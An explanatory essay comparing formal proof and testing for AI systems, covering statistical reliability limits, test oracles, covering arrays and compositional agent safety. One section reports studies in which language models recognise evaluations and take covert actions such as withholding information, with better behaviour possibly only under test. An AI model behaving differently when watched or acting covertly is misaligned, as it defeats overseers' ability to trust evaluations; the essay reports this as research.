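# Proving and Testing AI Systems: Cost, Coverage and Reliability

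## What does a proof establish that a test does not?

Verification means finding out whether a system does what its makers intend. There are two main ways to verify a computer system. Testers run it on chosen cases and look at the results. In formal verification, people write a mathematical description of the system and prove from it that a statement holds in every case the description covers. Computer scientists have applied formal verification to circuits, compilers and the cores of operating systems for decades. Both methods are now in use on AI systems. An AI system here means the trained model (the network of numbers that training produces, such as the language model behind a chatbot) together with the software that connects it to tools, data and other models.

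The difference between proving and testing matters most for compositions, which are systems made by connecting components. A company may connect a language model to a calendar, a payment service and a second language model, then replace one of them a month later. Each arrangement is a different composition, and nobody will ever run most of the possible ones. Whether evidence from the compositions people have run applies to the others depends on the kind of evidence.

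### The terms

Suppose a shop's chat assistant can pay refunds of up to 100 euros on its own but needs an employee's approval for anything larger. A *test* is a run on one chosen case that ends with a verdict. For example, a tester types in a complaint about a 250-euro coat and checks whether money leaves the account. The verdict comes from a *test oracle*, the person or program that decides whether the outcome is correct. A short script that reads the payment log can check the refund. A person, or a second language model with grading instructions, usually judges whether the assistant answered politely, and either can be wrong.

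A *property* is a statement that is true or false of a system, such as "every refund above 100 euros has an earlier approval by an employee". A *specification* states precisely what the system must or must not do, and normally contains several properties. The shop's specification would also require that each refund goes back to the card used for payment and that no order is refunded twice. "Treat customers fairly" is not a specification, because two careful people could watch the same conversation and disagree about whether the assistant had complied.

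Proving the refund property requires a *formal model*, the mathematical description that the proof is about. (This is different from the trained model.) The formal model can be quite small, but it has to contain the amount, whether an approval exists, and the payment software's rule for letting a request through to the bank. It can represent the language model as a source of arbitrary text, and the proof then succeeds if the payment software blocks the unapproved refund whatever the chatbot writes.

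Soundness and completeness describe the verifier, which is the program or method that attempts the proof. A *sound* verifier never declares a false property proved. If a voucher code lets a customer skip the approval step, and the formal model includes vouchers, a sound verifier will not report that the refund property holds. A *complete* verifier settles every question in its scope, given enough time. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" for a photo-sorting network even if its labels never change when the picture gets slightly brighter. When designers cannot have both, they often give up completeness, because an "unknown" creates extra work, while one false "proved" casts doubt on all the tool's other results.

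*Coverage* is the share of inputs, states or combinations to which a body of evidence applies, and a coverage figure means little unless the reader knows which of these was counted. If the shop serves customers in 12 languages, with 4 payment methods and 3 kinds of account, there are 144 combinations, and testers who have tried 36 of them have covered a quarter. The same 36 tests cover almost none of the possible customer messages.

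### One identity, checked both ways

A small example shows the contrast in full. XOR, short for "exclusive or", is an operation on binary numbers that compares them digit by digit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. So 1100 XOR 1010 is 0110. Applying 1010 a second time gives 1100, the number at the start. Simple ciphers work this way: the sender XORs a message with a key, and the receiver XORs the result with the same key to get the message back. The claim is that for any two 32-bit numbers x and y,

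(x XOR y) XOR y = x.

A tester who wants to be certain has to try every pair of values for x and y. Each has 2^32 possible values, so there are 2^64 pairs, or about 18 billion billion. At a billion pairs a second, trying them all takes about 585 years. After a day, the tester has tried about five pairs in every million.

The proof takes one line:

(x XOR y) XOR y = x XOR (y XOR y) = x XOR 0 = x.

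The first step uses associativity, the law that the brackets may move. The next uses the law that any number XORed with itself gives 0, and the last uses the law that XOR with 0 changes nothing. These laws need checking too, but XOR treats each digit separately, so checking them on single digits is enough. Associativity has eight cases and the other two laws have two each. These twelve checks can be done on paper, and they establish the laws for numbers of any length. The same proof therefore covers 64-bit numbers, for which the tester would need roughly 10^22 years instead of 585.

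This proof is *algebraic* because it uses no particular x or y. It derives the property from laws about an operation instead of from individual runs, so it also covers any other operation that obeys the same three laws. One such operation takes two folders and keeps the files that are in exactly one of them, with the empty folder in place of 0. When the operation is connecting components, the law people look for is often closure. A property is *closed under composition* if every permitted combination of components has it whenever the components themselves do.

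Laws can also fail where one expects them to hold. In school arithmetic, (x + y) − y = x is as obvious as the XOR identity. But most computers store non-whole numbers to a limited number of digits, in a format called floating point that neural networks normally use, and in the usual 64-bit version the equation does not always hold. With x = 1 and y = 10^20, the sum rounds to 10^20 and the result is 0. This one test refutes the law, although a million tests with small whole numbers would all have passed.

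Besides algebraic proof, there are three large families of formal methods. In model checking, a program examines every state that a formal model can reach, often in large groups, and reports any that violate the property. In constraint solving, a solver looks for values that would break the property, here an x and a y for which the identity fails. If it can show that there are none, the property holds. In interactive theorem proving, a person, now often with an AI's help, writes the proof in a formal language, and a *proof checker*, a small program such as the kernel of Lean or Rocq, confirms every step. The families overlap. For example, the XOR line above is easy to write in Lean, and a constraint solver would also prove it quickly.

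### Dijkstra's remark

The most famous sentence on this subject comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970), who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that program testing can be used to "show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". He reached this conclusion by the same kind of count as the one above. His university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. *On the reliability of programs*, a lecture text from the same series of manuscripts, gives a figure of 30,000 years because it assumes a speed of 2^14 multiplications a second. Dijkstra (1972) repeated the remark in his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, and called testing "hopelessly inadequate" for showing that bugs are absent.

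Dijkstra argued that all of those multiplications have to be right, even though the machine will only ever perform a tiny fraction of them, because nobody knows in advance which ones it will have to perform. He also pointed out that a programmer who writes "the product of a and b" deliberately ignores the values of a and b, and may do so only if the circuit is right for all of them. Similarly, the shop with the chat assistant can't tell in advance which messages its customers will send, though they will send only a tiny fraction of all possible messages.

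Taken literally, the remark is too strong. The newsletter article *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has finitely many inputs, one can prove it correct by trying them all. The twelve single-digit checks behind the XOR proof were exhaustive tests of this kind. The article adds that even when there are infinitely many inputs, tests show the absence of bugs for the inputs tried. This is less certain for most chatbots, which pick their words partly at random and so may answer a message correctly today but incorrectly tomorrow. Passed tests also give statistical information about untried cases, if the testers drew their cases in the right way.

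Most of Dijkstra's argument still holds. That part concerns mechanisms that have far too many inputs to test them all and that the tester treats as a black box, looking only at inputs and outputs. Dijkstra concluded that the only hope of showing convincingly that such a mechanism is correct is to reason from its internal structure. The XOR proof does this on a very small scale, since it relies on knowing that the operation handles each digit separately.

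### What the proof is about

The comparison so far favours proof, but a proof covers every case of a formal model, whereas a test examines the real system in a few cases.

Dijkstra wrote that anyone who proves a program correct for an ideal world should not be amazed when it goes wrong on an imperfect machine. His remedy was to state first which properties the proof needs from the machine, so that someone can check whether the machine has them. He had learned this from his own mistake. When he and his colleagues implemented the programming language ALGOL 60, they decided that "x = y" should be true even if the two numbers differed in the last stored digit, because rounding errors would otherwise have made equality very rare. But this meant that a could equal b, and b could equal c, without a being equal to c. A proof that inferred a = c from a = b and b = c was still valid, but it did not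 apply to their machine. They soon reversed the decision.

A test requires no such assumption about the machine, because it runs on the actual chip, with the actual compiler, network connection and trained weights. It therefore also exercises things that nobody thought to describe. Suppose the shop has its proof that no unapproved refund above 100 euros gets past the payment software. If that software sends amounts in cents and the bank reads them as euros, a permitted refund of 90 euros pays out 9,000. The proof is still correct for its formal model, which did not include the bank. A single test with a real account would have exposed the mistake. Errors like this, in the formal model or in the specification itself, cause a large share of the failures in verified systems.

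### Which parts of an AI system have a specification

A proof first requires a specification, and the lack of one is a much more serious obstacle for some parts of an AI system than for others. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) describes an agentic system, one that receives goals and chooses its own steps, as a changing arrangement of model, tools, data, authority, context and human oversight. A rougher division is enough for discussing what can be proved: the agent framework, the tools, the code that the system generates, and the trained model.

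The agent framework is the conventional software that passes a model's outputs to tools and returns the results. Rules for this software, including the shop's refund rule, concern definite facts, such as whether an approval came before a payment or whether a file is inside a particular folder. These rules can therefore usually be specified precisely, although often nobody has written the specification down.

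Some tools can be specified more completely than others. A calculator has a complete specification, and a database has a fairly good one. The documentation for a web search specifies the format of the reply, but no document can guarantee that the returned pages are true or free of text meant to mislead the language model. We can still prove things about the whole system if we assume, as we did for the chatbot, that such a tool may return anything in the right format.

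Generated code, meaning programs that a model writes on request, has a definite meaning that one can reason about, like any other program. Whether it also has an exact specification depends on the request. "Make the homepage look friendlier" has no exact specification, but "Sort these invoices by date" does: the output is in order of date and contains the same invoices as the input. The second condition is easy to forget, but without it a program that always returns an empty list would pass.

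A trained model is unusual because describing it formally takes almost no work. The network is already a long formula, and its developers have every number in it. But they lack a specification. Nobody has written down in mathematics what makes an email spam or a summary faithful, and if somebody could, there would be much less reason to train a network for the job. Developers instead use labelled examples, which define the right answer only for those examples. Some narrow properties are precise enough to prove, such as that a picture's label stays the same so long as no pixel changes by more than one per cent, but such a proof does not establish that the label is right. Dykstra draws a related distinction between understanding the code that calls a model, whose logic people can trace, and understanding how the model behaves in context, which they can only characterise statistically.

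Testing requires less than proof here, because a specification has to define correct behavior for every case in advance, while a test oracle only has to judge the case at hand. Someone who could not define a faithful summary can still compare a summary with the original and see that the main point is missing. For most of what people want from a trained model, tests are therefore the available evidence, and their value depends on how many there were and how the testers chose them.

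## How much does a run of passed tests guarantee?

Testers who draw their cases at random from the conditions of use learn something about the cases they did not try: a limit on how often the system fails. Suppose it fails each test with the same unknown probability p, and no test affects another. It then passes one test with probability 1 − p and all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a run without any failure takes a lot of luck. By convention, statisticians reject every value of p that would produce such luck less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they cannot reject is the 95 per cent upper limit, and solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

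p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.0003, or three failures in 10,000 actions. A system that takes 10 million actions a day could still fail about 3,000 times a day. The same test results are also consistent with a system that never fails. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the testers would need about 30 million tests without a failure, which is as many actions as the system takes in three days.

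The formula does not depend on the number of possible inputs, so ten thousand random pairs are enough to put the same limit on errors in the XOR identity. This is much weaker than the one-line proof, since the identity could still fail for up to 0.03 per cent of the pairs, which is more than five million billion.

In classical statistics, the 95 per cent means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing every test (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*). It does not mean that this particular system has a 95 per cent probability of being better than the limit. Calculating that probability requires Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a probability distribution over the possible failure rates (the prior) and revises it after seeing the test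 results. The prior has to come from other evidence, such as the record of similar systems. When the required failure rate is very low, the result depends almost entirely on the prior.

### The results of 1993

A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition in 10^9 hours of operation. Such a strict limit is reasonable because, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft at this rate still has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

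In the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to show such a rate by testing, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a 10^-9 probability of failure on a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of 10^10 hours, so testers with one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel they would wait 114 years, and projects of this kind can rarely afford more than ten copies.

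Butler and Finelli also examined ways to avoid such long tests. Testing faster than real time helps if the system receives inputs rarely. A system that receives one input a month needs only about 16 days of testing if each test takes a tenth of a second, but a flight controller handles ten or more inputs every second, so testing it at that speed would save no time. Another approach is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. They tried this with published data on six programs and generously assumed that the trend would continue until the failure rate was low enough. Finding the last bug that had to be fixed would still have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

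Their third case was redundancy, where three teams write the same program separately and the majority output wins. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more fail together only about three times in 10^12 runs. But to confirm that the failures are independent, testers would have to measure the rate of joint failures, which is as low as the rate they wanted to avoid measuring. Knight and Leveson also found evidence against independence when they ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and joint failures were much more common than they would be if the versions failed independently.

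Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics. They derived that, for an observer who starts with no relevant beliefs, the chance of running another t hours without a failure after t failure-free hours is one half. After a thousand failure-free hours, the system has an even chance of lasting another thousand and roughly a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting a further million. To have even odds of 10^9 hours without a failure, the observer must first see 10^9 failure-free hours.

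A strong prior belief in a system's reliability could make up for limited testing, but the belief might have to supply almost all of the confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how confident an observer would have to be beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system had a 50 per cent chance of lasting a million hours. In their example, the observer already had to give it a 46 per cent chance, so the test added only four percentage points.

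Part of the difficulty is that faults that often cause errors show up first, while those that rarely do remain. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that how much one can show depends on the system and on how much testing somebody is willing to pay for. They reject the idea, common among later writers, that these papers set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. This matters for AI systems because a chatbot can go through thousands of test conversations in parallel, so the 30 million clean tests from above are expensive but not unreasonable. Physical systems are still hard to test on this scale. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, puts the requirement for safety-critical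 tasks at around 10^-8 failures per hour and calls that level currently impossible to achieve with AI components. He asserts this without deriving it, but by the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets the requirement would take 300 million hours without a failure. Ten thousand vehicles, already on the road, would have to drive day and night for more than three years to collect those hours.

### When the assessor doubts the tests

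Few assessors can justify a complete prior. With conservative Bayesian inference, a method developed largely after 1993, they need to state only what their evidence supports, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000". Infinitely many priors fit such a statement. The method uses the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the tests, so the resulting confidence is a minimum.

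Salako and Zhao used it to study doubts about independence. Their model adds a second quantity to the failure rate, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If this equals the failure rate, the tests are independent. If it equals 1, every test ends the way the first one did, so 10,000 passes provide no more evidence than one. They took three priors for a target of one failure in 10,000 demands and added a 5 per cent probability that the outcomes were positively correlated. As clean tests accumulated, the minimum confidence at first rose almost as fast as it would have under independence, then peaked and fell towards zero. Salako and Zhao prove that in their model the minimum confidence always falls towards zero eventually if the assessor gives positive correlation any probability above zero.

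If a system fails on average once in 20,000 demands, comfortably within the target, it should fail about 50 times in a million independent tests. If it never fails in those tests, either it is far better than anyone had reason to expect or something is wrong with the tests. They may be too easy, or the oracle may be missing failures, and either problem would explain a long clean run as well as a short one.

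The result is a worst case, and an assessor with other beliefs may reasonably become more confident. Salako and Zhao mention preliminary results in which the effect is much weaker when there is some reason to think the software has no faults at all. That might be a fair belief about the few lines of code that block unapproved refunds, but it hardly ever is about a language model. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds that when the evidence from before the tests is weak, testing can become futile for a conservative assessor, who grows more doubtful with each success. For that assessor, checking whether the tests are hard enough would be more useful than another million passes.

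### Do AI systems meet the assumptions?

The 3/n limit assumes that the tests are sampled from the conditions of use, that they are independent, that the system doesn't change and that the oracle is correct. All four assumptions are harder to meet with AI systems.

A system's failure rate depends on its environment, and in 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. Suppose the shop's employees write 10,000 test messages in standard English, and the assistant handles all of them. If 1 per cent of real messages are in a dialect that nobody tested, and the assistant fails on 5 per cent of those, its failure rate in use is at least 0.05 per cent, which is above the supposed upper limit of 0.03 per cent. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, lists poor relevance to real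 deployment among the standing problems of testing AI systems, along with the labour of labelling test data and the lack of adequate coverage metrics.

Ordinary software treats a tester's input like any other unless someone has programmed it not to. Language models can tell the difference. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Across random pairs of one test and one real case, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time. The human comparison group did so 92 per cent of the time.

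Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained models not to take covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from the user. For OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be an evaluation. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it, so they could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment.

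A model that behaves better whenever something looks like a test is a worse problem for the statistics than a badly chosen sample. Testers can fix the dialect problem by collecting more varied messages, but here extra tests of the same kind only measure the better behaviour more precisely. Copying real conversations word for word should help with a chatbot. It's harder with an agent that sends payments or deletes files, because testers usually have to replace the bank or file system with an imitation, which can reveal that the agent is being tested.

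Tests can also lack independence for a more mundane reason, which is that test sets for language models often contain many variations on a few ideas. If 10,000 test messages consist of 100 complaints, each in 100 wordings, and the assistant treats all wordings of a complaint alike, the testers have in effect run only 100 tests. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent, and the system with 10 million actions a day could fail nearly 300,000 times a day. Most test sets fall between fully independent tests and this kind of repetition, and it is hard to say where.

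The assumption that AI developers break most often is that the system stays unchanged. A provider may replace the model behind a product, or an engineer may reword its standing instructions or connect a new tool, which also creates a new combination of components. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that even a bug fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault might be. On a strict reading, the count of clean tests returns to zero after every change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites recent conservative methods that let an assessor keep some evidence from before a change if they can argue that the new version is an improvement, but this is often uncertain for a retrained network.

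### When the oracle is wrong

An oracle that passes wrong outcomes makes the system look more reliable than it is, while one that fails correct outcomes makes it look less reliable. If the oracle catches only a random half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If it never detects a certain kind of failure, such as a polite answer with a false delivery date, the passed tests set no upper limit on the rate of that kind of failure.

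If the oracle rejects correct outcomes, the system looks worse than it is. The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems long used to compare models. The model changes the code, and automated tests decide whether the change solves the problem. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. Epoch AI (2026) reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that at least 59.4 per cent of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI chose these problems because models failed on them, so the percentage does not apply to the rest of the set. Still, at least 82 problems, about 16 per cent of the whole set, had such tests. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which tends to inflate scores. A score on this benchmark therefore contains errors in both directions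 and cannot be corrected by simple subtraction.

Automated tests for code are among the better oracles available, meaning ways to decide whether a system's output is correct. A safety monitor in a self-driving car is harder to judge, because the right answer may depend on what would have happened without it. If the monitor brakes and there is no collision, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts have to simulate the journey without the braking, and they warn that the result depends on the simulation's model.

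Salako and Muhammad also show that a verdict can be correct but not detailed enough. A monitor can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm, and some logs record only that it failed. An assessor may know so little about how the errors divide between the two kinds that, for all they can tell, every monitor that meets the target might produce only misses. In that case one false alarm rules out all such monitors, so the minimum confidence drops to zero and no number of later successes restores it. If the log records only "failure", the same calculation allows confidence to recover after a finite number of successes. The assessor with less information ends up more confident, which is why Salako and Muhammad call such conclusions dangerously optimistic. An assessor who can show that neither kind of error is vanishingly rare avoids this problem. Companies that log their agents' work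 as "task failed", without recording how it failed, have the same gap in their records.

The hardest tasks may have no oracle for the whole answer. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, consider mathematical problems that people can no longer grade reliably. In their scheme, other models act as critics and look for a specific error in an answer, such as a counterexample to one step. A panel of models judges the alleged error, and a person decides if the panel is split. It is often possible to check one step of an answer that is too long to check in full. If the error is real, the answer is wrong, but if the critics find nothing, Marro and colleagues conclude only that the answer survived scrutiny. Dijkstra's remark about bugs therefore applies here even to a single test, because the oracle can show that an answer contains an error but not that it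 contains none.

### Adversaries

The 3/n limit weights each failure by how often its input turns up. Attackers choose their inputs, so the limit doesn't apply to how often they can cause a failure. Suppose one message in a billion makes the shop's assistant reveal another customer's address. At 10 million messages a day, ordinary customers would trigger the fault about once in 100 days, and a random test set of any normal size would miss it. Once somebody finds the wording and posts it on a forum, the assistant can receive it a thousand times in an afternoon. The random tests gave an accurate limit for ordinary customers, but security depends on whether such a message exists and how hard it is to find.

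Testers can play the attacker, which is called red teaming. A successful attack reveals a real fault, but a failed one shows only that these testers did not break the system with these methods in the time they had. Drawing random samples from past attacks also helps little, because the resulting limit is valid only for those attacks, and attackers drop methods that stop working. *Science of Safe AI* makes a related criticism of research on language models, where attacks still depend on hand-crafted prompts, and calls for guarantees that extend to threats not seen during training.

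### What tests do well

Tests are very good at finding faults that are not rare. If a fault occurs in one action out of 1,000, 10,000 representative tests have a 99.995 per cent chance of revealing it, even if nobody suspected it. Tests also run the real system and need no formal model, which is a large advantage when a language model talks to the public.

A failed test also gives developers a specific case to work with, such as a message that produced a wrong refund. They can rerun it, look for the cause and keep the case for the next version. Tests that are too similar to each other or unlike real use can't support a claim of reliability, but a failure in one can still refute it, as long as the oracle is right about the failure. Butler and Finelli made the same point about experiments on redundant software, which could disprove the independence assumption but never confirm it at the failure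 rates aviation needs.

Many tasks have much looser requirements than aviation. If the shop can accept one wrong answer in 1,000 about its opening hours, about 3,000 tests without a failure are enough, provided the test questions resemble what customers ask and someone has checked the answers against the actual hours.

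## What do tests of the parts say about combinations nobody has tried?

A company that can connect 50 tools to its agent has 1,225 pairs of tools, 19,600 sets of three, and 2^50, or about 10^15, sets of any size. At one test a second, testers would need 20 minutes to test every pair, five and a half hours to test every set of three, and about 36 million years to test every set of any size. If the order in which the agent uses the tools matters, each set of three becomes six sequences, for a total of 117,600.

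Random tests of the combinations in use still provide the usual upper limit on the average failure rate, but very little information about any particular new combination. To assess a new one, people have to reason from tests of single tools and small groups, which always requires some assumption about how the tools interact.

### Covering every pair with six tests

One test can exercise many pairs of values at once, so testers need far fewer than one test per pair. In combinatorial testing, they first list the factors that can vary, such as the customer's language or whether the calendar is connected, and the values each factor can take. Then they choose tests so that every combination of values of any t factors appears at least once. The resulting table, with one row per test and one column per factor, is a *covering array* of strength t. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker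 and colleagues, 2011) defines it for on/off options. For t = 2, any two columns must contain off-off, off-on, on-off and on-on.

Ten on/off options allow 2^10 = 1,024 settings, but six tests cover every pair (1 means on):

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
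| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Covering arrays* (Dwyer and Stevens, 2022), a documentation page for the mathematics software SageMath, describes the construction, which dates from 1973. Every option is off in test 1 and on in exactly three of the other five tests. There are ten ways to choose three tests out of five, and each option gets a different one. Any two options, say A and B, are both off in test 1. Because they are on in different sets of three tests, some test has A on and B off, and another has A off and B on. Two sets of three tests out of five must overlap, since 3 + 3 is more than 5, so some test has both on.

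With nine tests, the same construction covers every pair among up to 56 options, which is enough for the 50 tools. The number of tests also grows slowly with the number of factors in other arrays. According to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the number of tests in a t-way array is proportional to v^t log n for n factors with v values each. Going from 50 factors to 2,500 therefore roughly doubles the number of tests. Adding values increases the number faster, because doubling v multiplies the size of a four-way array by 16. NIST recommends fewer than about ten values per factor and has produced test sets for more than 2,000 factors.

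The six tests above can miss faults that depend on three options together. A and F are both on in test 2, A and J in test 4, and F and J in tests 5 and 6, but no test has all three on, so they would all miss a fault that needs that combination. Ten options have 960 three-way settings, and six tests can cover at most 720 of them.

### How many factors does a failure involve?

Whether such gaps matter depends on how many factors must combine to cause a real failure. NIST researchers studied this between 1999 and 2004. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors triggered most failures, and that progressively fewer failures required three, four or more. A typical two-factor fault appears only when the altitude is 0 and the volume is below 2.2. The researchers saw no failure that required more than six factors, and NIST's *Combinatorial testing* reports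 that none has been found since.

NIST infers that tests of all four-way to six-way combinations are "effectively exhaustive", and in several studies such tests caught every fault that exhaustive testing caught. But NIST says on the same page that there is no guarantee of finding all defects. In an older summary of six studies, in which the maximum number of factors in a failure ranged from four to six, NIST's Rick Kuhn called the data "certainly not conclusive". In one of the six, the researchers had planted the errors themselves. There may also be a selection effect, because people can only count the factors in failures they noticed and diagnosed, and a failure that needs eight unusual conditions at once is the kind they would notice last.

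A covering array guarantees that every combination of values for any t factors occurs in some test. Passing every test shows that the system has no faults only if each fault depends on at most t factors, appears whenever those factors have the values that trigger it, and produces an outcome that the test oracle recognises as wrong. The testers must also have listed the right factors and values.

These conditions are reasonable for a lot of ordinary software, including most agent frameworks, but all of them are harder to meet with language models. If a model mishandles a certain pair of tools in one run out of ten, a single test of that pair will miss the fault nine times out of ten. The model also may not use every tool that is connected. In most of the nine tests for the 50 tools, about 30 tools are connected at once, and the model may well call only two of them. The runs would then test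 hardly any of the pairs that the array is meant to cover. Testers would have to give the agent tasks that require each pair and check the logs to confirm that it used both tools.

With a trained network, it is also harder to discover that a factor is missing from the list. For ordinary code, NIST recommends checking whether the tests made the program take every branch, since an unused branch suggests that the testers left something out. A trained network has no programmer-written branches to check. It seems plausible that failures involving only a few factors are common in ordinary software because programmers rarely write a condition with more than a few variables. If so, there may be less reason to expect the same pattern in a trained network.

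### Combined changes to one model's input

Researchers have nevertheless carried the method over to machine learning. *FairSense* (2025) uses covering arrays to choose which configurations of a system to simulate, since simulating all of them would take too long. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes DeepCT, which treats a network's neurons as the factors. It keeps a table of the combinations of neuron activity that the tests have produced and generates inputs to fill the gaps, which takes a lot of computation for large models. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that combinatorial testing assumes most failures depend on only a few factors, and that earlier methods for neural networks aimed for diverse inputs without predicting how the factors interact.

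Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, checked what tests of single changes miss by running every combination. They gave 1,500 questions to four vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. For each question, they prepared 20 altered pictures (five kinds of change, such as blur, at four strengths) and 20 altered wordings, with changes such as typing errors. This gave 40 single changes and 400 combinations of a changed picture with a changed wording. In one case, a model answered "Black" when either the picture was slightly blurred or look-alike characters replaced some letters of the question, but "Brown" when both changes were made.

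One of the models, Qwen2.5-VL, answered 540 questions correctly both in their original form and with each of the 40 changes applied alone. It got 155 of these (29 per cent) wrong under at least one combination of changes. The newer Qwen3-VL did so on 170 of 658 questions (26 per cent). These failures would be hard to see in an average score, because only about 0.5 per cent of the individual combined tests failed. About 90 per cent of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang reran the tests, so random variation explains few of them. They reviewed 71 of the failures by hand and judged 57 to be valid.

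They then asked what share of the affected questions a smaller set of tests would have found. For the two Qwen models, a pairwise covering array of 25 tests found 53 and 57 per cent on average. Starting with the strongest changes found 65 and 68 per cent with the same number of tests, and ordering the tests by where other models had failed found about 80 per cent.

The covering array did badly because of how Wan and Wang had to define the factors. They used four factors: the kind and strength of the change to the picture, and the kind and strength of the change to the wording. A failure that needs weak blur together with moderate letter confusion then involves all four, so a pairwise array may miss it. If the 20 pictures were instead treated as the values of one factor and the 20 wordings as the values of another, the same failure would involve only two factors, but covering all pairs would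 take all 400 tests. NIST's limit of six factors holds either way, but it doesn't reduce the number of tests needed here.

These models are small by 2026 standards, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the study combined changes to one model's input instead of connecting several models. But it directly tested whether models that handle each change separately also handle the changes together, and for roughly one question in four they did not.

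### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

If people know the rules for combining components, they can calculate what a combination can do without running it. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, does this for capabilities, such as searching for flights. Each rule lists the capabilities it requires and the capabilities it produces, and it applies only when all the required ones are present. Spera represents this as a directed hypergraph, in which each capability is a node and one rule can join several nodes at once.

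The *closure* of a set of capabilities is everything that it eventually leads to. A simple algorithm finds it by applying every rule whose preconditions are in the set, adding the results, and repeating until nothing new appears. A faster version gives each rule a counter that starts at the rule's number of preconditions. When a capability joins the set, the counter of every rule that needs it drops by one, and a rule fires when its counter reaches zero. With n capabilities and m rules of at most k preconditions each, the work grows in proportion to n + mk, so even a long list of rules takes little time.

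Spera's running example is a trip to Paris. An agent that can interpret the customer's request gains the ability to search for flights, search for hotels and check visa requirements. It gets no further because comparing prices also requires the customer's profile. A second agent that has only the profile gains nothing. Together they can compare prices, which lets them book the flight and the hotel, and they eventually gain all twelve capabilities in the example, including selling insurance. Under a company specification that agents must not be able to book flights, both agents comply when checked separately, but the pair does not.

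An example with three nodes proves the theorem. Suppose one agent has u1 and another has u2. The only rule is that u1 and u2 together give f, which is forbidden. The closure of {u1} is {u1} and the closure of {u2} is {u2}, so each agent is safe alone. The closure of {u1, u2} is {u1, u2, f}, so together they can reach f. The property "cannot reach f" is therefore not closed under composition. This could not happen if every rule had a single precondition, because two agents together could then reach only what one or the other could reach alone.

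A test of the pair would have exposed this fault, but other faults can require larger groups. If a rule needs five capabilities, testing every group of four will not reveal the danger of having all five. Limiting every rule to two preconditions does not help much. Suppose u1 and u2 give a, u3 and u4 give b, and a and b give f. No rule needs more than two capabilities, yet reaching f requires all four starting capabilities, and with another layer of rules it would require eight. Testers who rely on NIST's rule would have to know the size of the smallest unsafe group, which can be much larger than the number of preconditions in any single rule.

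Spera acknowledges that logicians have long known the same fact about Horn clauses, which are if-then rules of exactly this form, and that security researchers have studied for decades how harmless permissions combine into a harmful one. Spera claims only that the application to AI agents is new. Spera works for Minerva CQ, and the paper's first page mentions a provisional patent on the methods, so there is a commercial interest in the conclusion that existing checks are inadequate.

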